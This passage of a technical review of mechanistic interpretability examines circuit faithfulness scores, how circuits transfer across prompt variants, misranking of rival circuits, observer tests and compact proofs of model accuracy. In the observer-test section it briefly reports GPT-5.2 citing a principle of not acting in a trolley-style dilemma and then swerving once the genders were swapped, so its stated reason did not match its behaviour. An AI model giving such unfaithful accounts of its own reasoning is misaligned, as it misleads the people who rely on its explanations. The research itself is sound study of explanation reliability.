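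Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits on the longer prompts. They found the same 26 attention heads, with 10 extra connections for one additional mention of Mary and 20 for two. These circuits had faithfulness scores of 77% and 78%. In the intact model, the suppressing heads receive information about both names, and which name they suppress more depends partly on which came first. One early head attends mostly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is Mary.

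A researcher could therefore have used the original work to predict correctly which heads would matter on the new prompts. Predictions from the list of connections would have been slightly wrong, and the three-step description would have led the researcher to expect the model to fail. The mechanism seems to be largely the same, so the explanation was mainly incomplete. The description took something true of prompts with one repeated name and stated it as a general rule about repeated names. A faithfulness score on ordinary IOI sentences could not have exposed this mistake.

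### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Finding a different circuit on new inputs is weak evidence that the mechanism has changed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were, and searched for circuits three times at each level of frequency and three times on a mixture of levels. The 75 circuits they found differed considerably in their connections, and those for rare tokens were larger.

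When the researchers tested each circuit on the other frequency levels, the differences between circuits had little effect. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by the circuits for most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches at the same frequency gave different circuits. A model often has several routes that do the same job, and small differences in the data can determine which the search keeps.

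These tests can detect a real change in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In models where separate ablations had shown that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. They might still miss small differences between frequency levels or inside individual components.

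This result weakens the conclusion Wu and colleagues draw from circuits with almost no overlap, because most of their evidence is about which connections each circuit contains. Rai and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they ran each circuit on the other variant's prompts. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the circuits shared a median of 45% of their combined connections, compared with about 55% in the other pairs. But pairs where only one circuit transferred had as much overlap as pairs where both did, so measuring overlap alone would not have identified the failures.

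A one-way transfer can mean either that one circuit contains the other's mechanism plus something extra, or that the two variants use different mechanisms that share some parts. Rai and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by grouping prompts by which connections seemed to matter for each. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups largely matched the variants, and in four of these pairs different circuits clearly worked for different variants. For the other pairs, this grouping was not consistently better than a random one, so most of the observed failures remain ambiguous.

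Ablating nodes rather than edges could make a circuit seem to work on new inputs when it does not. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ablating nodes, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections instead of only those in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Predicting errors from a circuit

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* contains a clear example of an explanation that predicted behaviour on new inputs. Researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each component had few connections. In one task, the model has to end a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]".

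The researchers traced how the model does this:

1. A channel in an early attention head detects opening brackets.
2. The head averages this signal over all the preceding tokens and stores the result as an estimate of nesting depth.
3. A later head compares the estimate with a threshold and adds the second closing bracket if the estimate is high enough.

Because the model relies on an average rather than a count, extra tokens could make it close the wrong number of brackets. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above 0.15 and one if it is below. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model wrongly closes only one. A flat list with one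 opening bracket in ten tokens also has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes one. If a two-token comment before the list contains another opening bracket, the average rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model wrongly closes two.

Both attacks worked. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list twice, and making a nested list very long made it leave out a bracket. The long-list attack worked on the complete model as well as the circuit, and the errors closely followed the activation that stores the depth estimate. This attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights are not sparse.

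This prediction came from reasoning about the explanation, which specifies the quantity the model computes and implies how that quantity changes with the input. From this, we can work out when the model should fail and which wrong answer it should give. The three-step account of IOI lists operations but not their relative strengths, so we can't use it to predict what happens when two names compete. The bracket account's extra detail would not raise its faithfulness score on ordinary prompts.

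The example is narrow, since the researchers chose three tasks for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each circuit. Someone who had never seen the circuit might also guess that very long lists cause errors, but would be less likely to predict the effect of a bracket in a comment. Sparse models of this kind also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Wu and colleagues found that different templates still activated different circuits in the sparse models they examined, so sparsity does not guarantee that an explanation found on one template will apply to another.

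### Predicting which models will generalise

Other recent studies use circuits to predict how well a model will perform on new inputs, but not which answers it will give. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) measured whether a model uses a consistent circuit across parts of a task, and found that this consistency predicts how well models handle longer problems, new structures and new combinations of familiar parts.

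Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, apply a similar idea to 48 image classifiers. They find a circuit for each class of object in each style of image, such as photographs or sketches, and compute:

alignment = average similarity of same-class circuits across styles − average similarity of different-class circuits across styles

A model scores well if it uses similar circuits to recognise a dog in a photograph and in a sketch, but a different circuit for a horse. On one benchmark, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.58 for a common method that compares activations. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the estimated ranking of models becomes correct as the number of styles grows. But the proof assumes that models that generalise better have higher alignment.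 This is the main point in question, and the support for it is the experimental correlation. The benchmark also has only four styles, so a guarantee for large numbers of styles is of limited practical use.

Circuits can also help to identify which answers are likely to be wrong. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to its answers in digits, then measured how strongly these neurons contributed to each answer in words.

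The answer was almost always wrong when the contribution was low, and was more likely to be right, though not always, when the contribution was high. Models whose digit and English circuits overlapped more were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant.

The method estimates whether the model's answer is right, but it can't predict the answer itself, because measuring the contribution requires running the model on the new sum and on a version with the plus and minus signs swapped. A simpler measure, how uncertain the model is about its next token, did about as well in English and better in the other two languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 20.4% of the variation in correctness for Spanish, compared with 5.3% for the circuit measure. The circuit measure added some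 information beyond uncertainty in all three languages.

Li and colleagues come closer to forecasting behaviour on new strings, because they look inside the model only while it processes familiar ones. A string is badly nested if at any point it has had more closing than opening parentheses. Some attention heads distinguish positions where this is true from those where it isn't. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, although they were no more accurate on familiar strings than models that only counted parentheses. A similar attention pattern predicted how models trained to turn English statements into questions would handle unfamiliar sentences.

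These heads are informative even when they don't carry out the rule. Li and colleagues found that some types suppressed the nesting rule, so ablating them made the model follow it more. In the English models, ablating the heads didn't change behaviour on new sentences. An attention pattern can therefore indicate which rule a model has learned without being part of the mechanism that applies it, and an ablation test would reject such a pattern even if it predicts behaviour well.

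Li and colleagues also found that the effects of ablating heads on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effects on new ones. Faithfulness scores use ablations on familiar inputs to identify which components belong in an explanation, but in these models such ablations poorly predicted which components mattered on unfamiliar inputs.

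## Does faithfulness pick the better of two circuits?

Automated methods can produce dozens of circuits for one task, and researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness. Earlier studies often judged a circuit by how much it overlapped with one worked out by hand. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) showed that this overlap can be badly misleading.

They studied edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast way to estimate how much each connection, or edge, matters. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so ablating them one at a time is slow. EAP estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

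estimated effect of an edge = (z′ − z) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input)

Here z is the activation sent along the edge on a normal prompt, and z′ is the activation on an altered one. The gradient is the slope of the loss at z. If the loss is flat there, EAP rates the edge as unimportant, even if the loss would change a lot on the way to z′. Hanna and colleagues' improved version, EAP-IG, averages the slope at five points along the way.

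EAP circuits contain most of the components in hand-made circuits, but this overlap is weaker evidence that the method works than it had seemed. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the known IOI circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had 51%. Missing a single edge can be enough to make a circuit unfaithful. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, probably because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP.

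Overlap between two circuits is also a poor guide to whether their tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming the category a thing belongs to. The two shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.20 on the category task.

A circuit with 0% faithfulness can't account for the behaviour, even if its components look familiar. Faithfulness scores are therefore good for ruling out circuits that fail badly, but it is harder to use them to choose between two circuits that both work fairly well.

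### Comparing circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues tested this choice on 14 tasks. Four use language models with published circuits: IOI, greater-than, the Python documentation task and a task about completing acronyms. The other ten use small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark in which the mechanism of each model is known. For each circuit S, the researchers calculated a faithfulness score F and a measure of held-out behaviour Q:

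F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, on 100 validation prompts)

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, on 100 other prompts

F was calculated separately with resampling, averages and zeros. Q always used resampling, with activations from three other prompts for each test prompt. In the greater-than task, unlike the others, Q measures whether the circuit gives a valid later year, whatever the model's answer was. F misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W when Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

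Geng and colleagues first made their own candidates by editing the known circuits, so that any misranking couldn't be caused by a search method. They replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit with the same number of components from outside it. The table shows the share of candidate pairs that were misranked on the language-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q from choosing the wrong circuit, in percentage points.

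| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zero ablation on the greater-than task, a researcher would have done slightly better by always choosing the circuit with the lower score.

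The misranking rates under resampling are low partly because many of the comparisons were easy. IOI circuits with one edge replaced agreed with the model on 99% of answers on average, while those with 75% of their edges replaced agreed on 48%, a difference that almost any sensible score could detect. When Geng and colleagues compared only the circuits with one edge replaced, faithfulness misranked 112 of 435 pairs (26%).

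Circuits from a real search tend to be similar in quality, so they are harder to rank. Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and made all the resulting circuits the same size as the known one. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which removes edges one by one if the output barely changes, and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. These are the results for the four language-model tasks together:

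| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

On InterpBench, the rates under resampling ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. For IOI, 23 of the 30 EAP-IG circuits had higher faithfulness under resampling than the published hand-made circuit but agreed with the model less often.

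Other formulas for faithfulness did no better. Across all the search results for the language-model tasks, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs under resampling, the difference in probabilities 17.6% and KL divergence 18.0%. Checking that all three agree doesn't catch every misranking, because every formula gave the worse circuit the higher score in 8.5% of comparisons, counting all three kinds of ablation.

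### How much a wrong choice costs

Under resampling, most choices were right, and the wrong ones usually made little difference. About 15% of the pairs from real searches had equal Q, so neither circuit was better. The KL score ordered about 79% of the remaining pairs correctly. The median loss from a wrong choice was 0.67 percentage points.

Some of these errors probably come from noise in Q. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement activations, most tasks have 300 answers per circuit, so one answer is worth 0.33 points. At least a quarter of the misranked pairs differed by no more than that. Suppose two circuits are equally good in general but give different answers on 4 of 100 test prompts. The difference between their measured accuracies would have a standard error of about 2 points. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they calculated these rates, so even a perfect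 faithfulness score would appear to misrank some pairs. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the bigger losses, but only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs from real searches had a loss of at least 5 points.

Whether other cases count as misrankings depends on what "better" means. Suppose the model gives Mary 51% and John 49%. One circuit gives Mary 49% and John 51%, so its KL divergence is only 0.0008, but it favours the wrong name. Another gives Mary 90% and John 10%, so it favours the right name, but its divergence is 0.49. Q ranks the second circuit higher because it depends only on which name is more likely. Someone who wants to predict the model's confidence would reasonably prefer the first. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ when two answers are almost equally likely.

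The losses under zero ablation are much harder to dismiss. Among the edited circuits for language-model tasks, the median loss was 14 points, and about two thirds of the misranked pairs lost at least 5. This is partly because Q uses resampling, so a faithfulness score based on zero ablation is being used to predict the result of a different ablation. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, circuits similarly did better when they were found with the same ablation that the test used.

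InterpBench is useful for deciding which ablation to trust because its correct circuits are known. Under resampling, these circuits agreed with their models on 97% to 100% of answers. Under zero ablation, they often scored below damaged copies. In one task, 129 of 180 edited copies scored higher than the correct circuit, although their agreement with the model was 61 percentage points lower on average. Under resampling, only 2 of the 180 scored higher. These results make a strong case against choosing circuits by zero ablation, but a much weaker one against choosing them by resampling.

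All of these rates are for pairs of circuits, but a researcher usually picks the top scorer from a whole pool. That circuit could be the best in the pool even if faithfulness ranks many lower-scoring pairs in the wrong order, or it could be worse than a circuit that scored below it.

### Changed inputs

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components don't compute what they normally would. The circuit that works best with these altered inputs can score higher than the one that better reproduces the model.

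For example, suppose the right answer depends on a signal x, which is either +1 or −1. Component h multiplies x by g, a signal from outside the circuit that is always 1 in the intact model. Component k doesn't use g, but it gets the sign of x right only 80% of the time. Resampling leaves g at 1, so a circuit containing h is always right and scores higher than one containing k. Zero ablation sets g to 0, so h outputs 0 and the circuit containing k scores higher. If g varied between prompts, resampling could cause the same reversal, because h would receive the value of g from another prompt.

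To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. Each had a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points, and the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness on both the validation and the held-out prompts. The procedure for each pair was:

1. Group the excluded edges by the component that receives them.
2. Choose some of these groups at random and give their edges the intact model's own activations for the current prompt. Leave the other edges ablated.
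3. Recalculate the faithfulness of both circuits on the validation prompts.
4. If the better circuit now scores higher, check that restoring the same edges also corrects the order on the held-out prompts.

They tried ten random choices of which groups to restore at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. At least one choice corrected the order in 96 of the 100 pairs. Restoring 80% of the groups worked for 92 pairs, and restoring 5% worked for 60. At the 5% level, the typical successful choice restored the inputs of a single component.

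The result shows that the ranking can depend on a few inputs from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistake, because the search had up to 50 chances to reverse each pair's order. If each attempt at the 80% level had an independent 22% chance of reversing the order, ten attempts would succeed for about 92% of pairs, which is the rate Geng and colleagues found. Checking the held-out prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but not restorations that reorder the two circuits by chance. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many become wrong. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls, and they present the restoration as a diagnostic, not as a new way to score circuits.

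Distortion also doesn't fully explain the errors under resampling. In that setting, Q and F use the same kind of ablation, so both measure the circuit with distorted inputs. They differ only in the prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. Of the 100 pairs, 50 came from this setting, and restoration corrected the order in 49 of them. This means that restoring some of the inputs made the KL score agree with the answers the circuits gave when their inputs were fully resampled.

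### Better on which prompts?

A correct ranking by Q does not show which circuit would predict the model better on a new kind of input. For IOI, all the test prompts have the names in the same order, so a circuit that always output the first name would have an almost perfect Q. Circuits often fail to transfer between variants of a task, so the ranking could easily change on a new variant.

Identifying the better of two circuits may also be of little use if both are poor. In the Python documentation task, the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of held-out answers, and circuits from the best search method averaged 37%. The better of two such circuits would still usually predict the wrong answer.

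### When many circuits share the best score

Sometimes several circuits tie for the best faithfulness score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. When the researchers ran each of its circuits with the rest of the network removed, 85 gave the right answer every time.

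They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. Both descriptions fit the neuron but lead to different accounts of how the rest of the circuit computes XOR. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent descriptions each, or about 45,500 in total.

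Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for neurons whose activations matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates, so a network with spare capacity may exaggerate the problem. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

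If several circuits share the best score, which one researchers publish may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed of the search. How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. All 85 XOR circuits give the right answer for every ordinary input, so anyone who only wants to predict the answer can use any of them. But circuits with different neurons can predict different effects from removing a neuron, and they might give different answers to an unusual input such as 0.5. Méloux and colleagues accept that some people will require only that an explanation supports prediction and control, but a perfect score is not enough for those who want to know which mechanism the network uses.

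Choosing the smallest of several equally faithful circuits can also leave researchers with an incomplete one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Nodes A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful when researchers set the missing nodes to zero. {A} and {B} tie for smallest, but both are incomplete. Researchers can identify {A, B} as the right circuit by changing one node at a time in the intact network. If the input is 1 and they set A to 0, the output stays at 1 because of B, whereas the circuit {A} implies that it should fall to 0. Setting B to 0 rules out {B} in the same way.

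Real language models also have rival circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found an IOI circuit in GPT-2 and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each chose the right name on every prompt, and removing either from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

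Most of these results use zero ablation and count only whether the circuit chooses the right name, and a circuit can easily pass that test in an unusual way. Chen and colleagues found that a circuit with three edges was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to one attention head and then to the output. The original IOI study had classified this head as one that lowers the score of the name it attends to. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every word. John appears twice, so his score probably falls further than Mary's, and the circuit answers "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer from a head that normally lowers that answer's score.

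Circuits found with a stricter score differ less from one another. Chen and colleagues also ran a different search method several times on IOI. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when it rewarded matching the model's full output probabilities. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from scoring them on very little of the model's behaviour.

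Other studies have also found that language models often have rival circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which they interpret as the same problem that Méloux and colleagues described. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

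### Comparing a circuit with random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six circuits. Some of the tests use random circuits as a baseline. Two of the six circuits came from Tracr models. The others were the IOI, greater-than and Python documentation circuits, and one for continuing a repeated sequence.

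Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** without the circuit, the rest of the model should perform in a way that is unrelated to the intact model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

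| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | passes | passes | passes |
| Repeated sequence | fails | passes | passes |
| Python documentation | fails | fails | passes |
| IOI | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | fails | fails | fails |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still predict the model's choices well. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt and the circuit's is 3.4, the circuit fails because it is always slightly weaker, but it predicts every choice correctly. Passing can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the tests detect no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

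Their comparisons with random circuits are more favourable. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, even when those contained 90% of the model's edges. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for these circuits' scores. But two rival circuits can both pass this test easily, so the test is better for rejecting a bad circuit than for choosing between good ones.

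Shi and colleagues also found that circuits of different sizes can be about equally faithful. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, without changing faithfulness much. Removing more edges from the IOI circuit sometimes improved its faithfulness and sometimes worsened it. They link this to the heads that make the right answer less likely.

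Measuring the damage from ablating a circuit is not a simple alternative to measuring faithfulness. Shi and colleagues conclude that this damage is not enough to judge a circuit by, because with resampling, ablating the whole model did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than ablating the circuit alone.

Comparing a circuit with circuits for other tasks is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating another task's. These circuits shared most of their components even when the tasks were unrelated. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within that task. A circuit of heads and MLPs can therefore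 beat every random circuit by containing parts that the model needs for almost every task.

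## Which test should decide between competing explanations?

Faithfulness scores are least reliable when two explanations are about equally good, which is when researchers most need a way to choose. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits from real searches, and faithfulness scores ranked 18% of the pairs in the wrong order even under resampling. Several other tests could decide such cases, but they measure different things, so the choice of test depends on the claims being compared.

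### Prompts on which the explanations disagree

If two explanations make the same prediction for a prompt, they are both right or both wrong, so the prompt can't show which is better. Suppose explanations A and B each predict which of two names a model will output on 1,000 prompts. They agree on 990 prompts, and 980 of these shared predictions are right. On the other 10, A is right nine times and B once. Overall accuracy is 98.9% for A and 98.1% for B, so they look almost equally good, even though A is far better on the only prompts where their predictions differ.

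A test that treats the two percentages as results from separate samples gives p = 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing the predictions prompt by prompt gives stronger evidence. If A and B were equally good on contested prompts, a split of nine to one or more uneven, in either direction, would happen only about 2% of the time. The other 990 prompts do not affect this calculation.

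Contested prompts are also easy to find, because researchers can see where two explanations disagree without running the model. If 1% of prompts are contested, they could work out both predictions for 10,000 candidate prompts and run the model only on the roughly 100 where the predictions differ. For circuits, they would still have to run both circuits on all the candidates. The comparison also leaves out mistakes that both explanations make. B makes 10 of A's 11 errors too, and comparing A with B would not help to explain those 10.

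Explanations that fit the same data usually disagree only on somewhat unusual prompts. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends controlled changes that keep the proposed mechanism working but break the shortcuts that compete with it. For example, a model might judge whether a second sentence follows from a first by comparing who did what, or by checking whether every word of the second appears in the first. After "The judge thanked the lawyer and left", both explanations predict "yes" for "The judge thanked the lawyer", but only the word-matching explanation predicts "yes" for "The lawyer thanked the judge". The sentences are ordinary English, so a surprising answer is unlikely to be a reaction to strange input.

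Even so, the model may use a different mechanism on the contested prompts, as some of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' small transformers seemed to do on unfamiliar strings. An explanation could then predict worse than its rival on those prompts and still be right about the original ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by looking first for contested prompts within the original distribution, and by checking that the same components matter on the contested and original prompts. If the mechanism has changed, the test still shows which explanation predicts better on the contested prompts, but not which one describes the original mechanism.

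### Observer tests

Many written explanations don't imply a definite answer for every prompt, so someone has to interpret them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues built a test around this step in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*:

1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient described in a short profile has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another profile from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age.
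3. A second language model, the observer, sees the first model's answer and predicts what it will answer for the new profile. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They then calculate the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

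If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, the gain is 7 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 35%. Dividing by the room for improvement makes easy and hard tasks more comparable, but the result becomes unstable when observers rarely make mistakes. On ordinary IOI sentences, going from 99.3% to 99.65% would count as a 50% gain.

Across 18 models, seven datasets and five observers, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, every observer made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

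This experiment tests what models write about themselves, not accounts of their internal mechanisms, and an explanation can help an observer without describing the real computation. Mayne and colleagues also gave observers explanations written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. With these explanations, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by between 1.7 and 3.0 points for the other four families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small, since explanations from a different family kept about nine tenths of the benefit.

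The same control would be very useful for mechanistic explanations. Someone who has seen only a model's inputs and outputs can write an explanation, for instance that the model answers with the name that occurs once. If observers predict the model's answers as well with that explanation as with an account of its attention heads, looking inside the model has not improved prediction. To compare two mechanistic explanations, researchers could give each to a separate group of observers and test both groups on contested prompts.

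The choice of questions matters too. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model compares weights to answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, so a wrong prediction would reveal little about the explanation. Some errors are also unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of only 77.8%.

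### Guaranteed accuracy

A test on a sample of prompts can miss rare failures, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a model. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. According to the explanation, the single attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to.

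There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the model. Knowing the model's structure allows shortcuts. With a single attention head, the model is guaranteed to get a sequence right if it gets the right answer on every simpler sequence made from that sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other, which leaves around 64³ combinations to check. If attention depends mainly on a number's size, the proof can treat all the much smaller numbers together by assuming the worst case.

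For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof must assume the most harmful value, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It is the opposite of Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which uses the least harmful constant.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
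| Also simplify two of the model's matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume more about how the model works, and the assumptions are only approximately true. An explanation is better if it guarantees more accuracy for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs that simplified the attention head in the same way, guarantees tended to be higher for models that fitted the simplification more closely.

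Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs because such proofs reward accuracy and simplicity together. A "circuit" that contains the entire model has perfect faithfulness, but it does poorly on this test because the proof based on it is as long as one that runs the model on every input.

A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the guarantee depends on how well someone wrote the proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one algebraic step from the third proof in the table, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation. The guarantee also covers only how often the model is right, not which inputs it will get wrong or what it will answer instead.

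### Three accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have used proofs of this kind in a dispute about networks that learn to combine rearrangements. For instance, if one rearrangement of five objects swaps the first two and another reverses the whole row, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Mathematicians call such a set of rearrangements a group, and combining two of them group multiplication. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

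In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. Stander and colleagues then studied the same kind of network and proposed an explanation based on cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. In their explanation, each neuron stays near zero if the answer belongs to a particular coset, and otherwise makes the network favour answers outside that coset.

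In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that was missing from both accounts. The network learns a small set of directions, such as five evenly spaced ones in four dimensions, and each rearrangement only shuffles them. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these directions. The neurons' outputs add up to a score for each candidate answer that depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. A network that worked exactly like this would treat every input the same way, so checking one input would be enough.

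Contested prompts could not settle this dispute. The networks got every input right, and all three accounts are accounts of how they get the right answer. Interventions didn't settle it either. Stander and colleagues had intervened on neurons and got results that fitted the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which they knew the coset account was false. They therefore compared how much accuracy each account could guarantee:

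1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in this network.
3. Calculate the most that this lead could shrink because the real network differs from the idealised one.
4. Count an input as guaranteed only if some of the lead must remain.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the lead could shrink by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the lead could shrink by 6, the input doesn't count, even if the real network gets it right.

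For all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, the coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0%. Their own account gave an average of 50.4%, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. The guarantee was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. When they inspected the networks, they found that 45 did not fit their account, because some of the direction pairs were missing or the neurons did not line up as they should. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The proofs therefore exposed a limit of the winning account too, even though all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had noticed.

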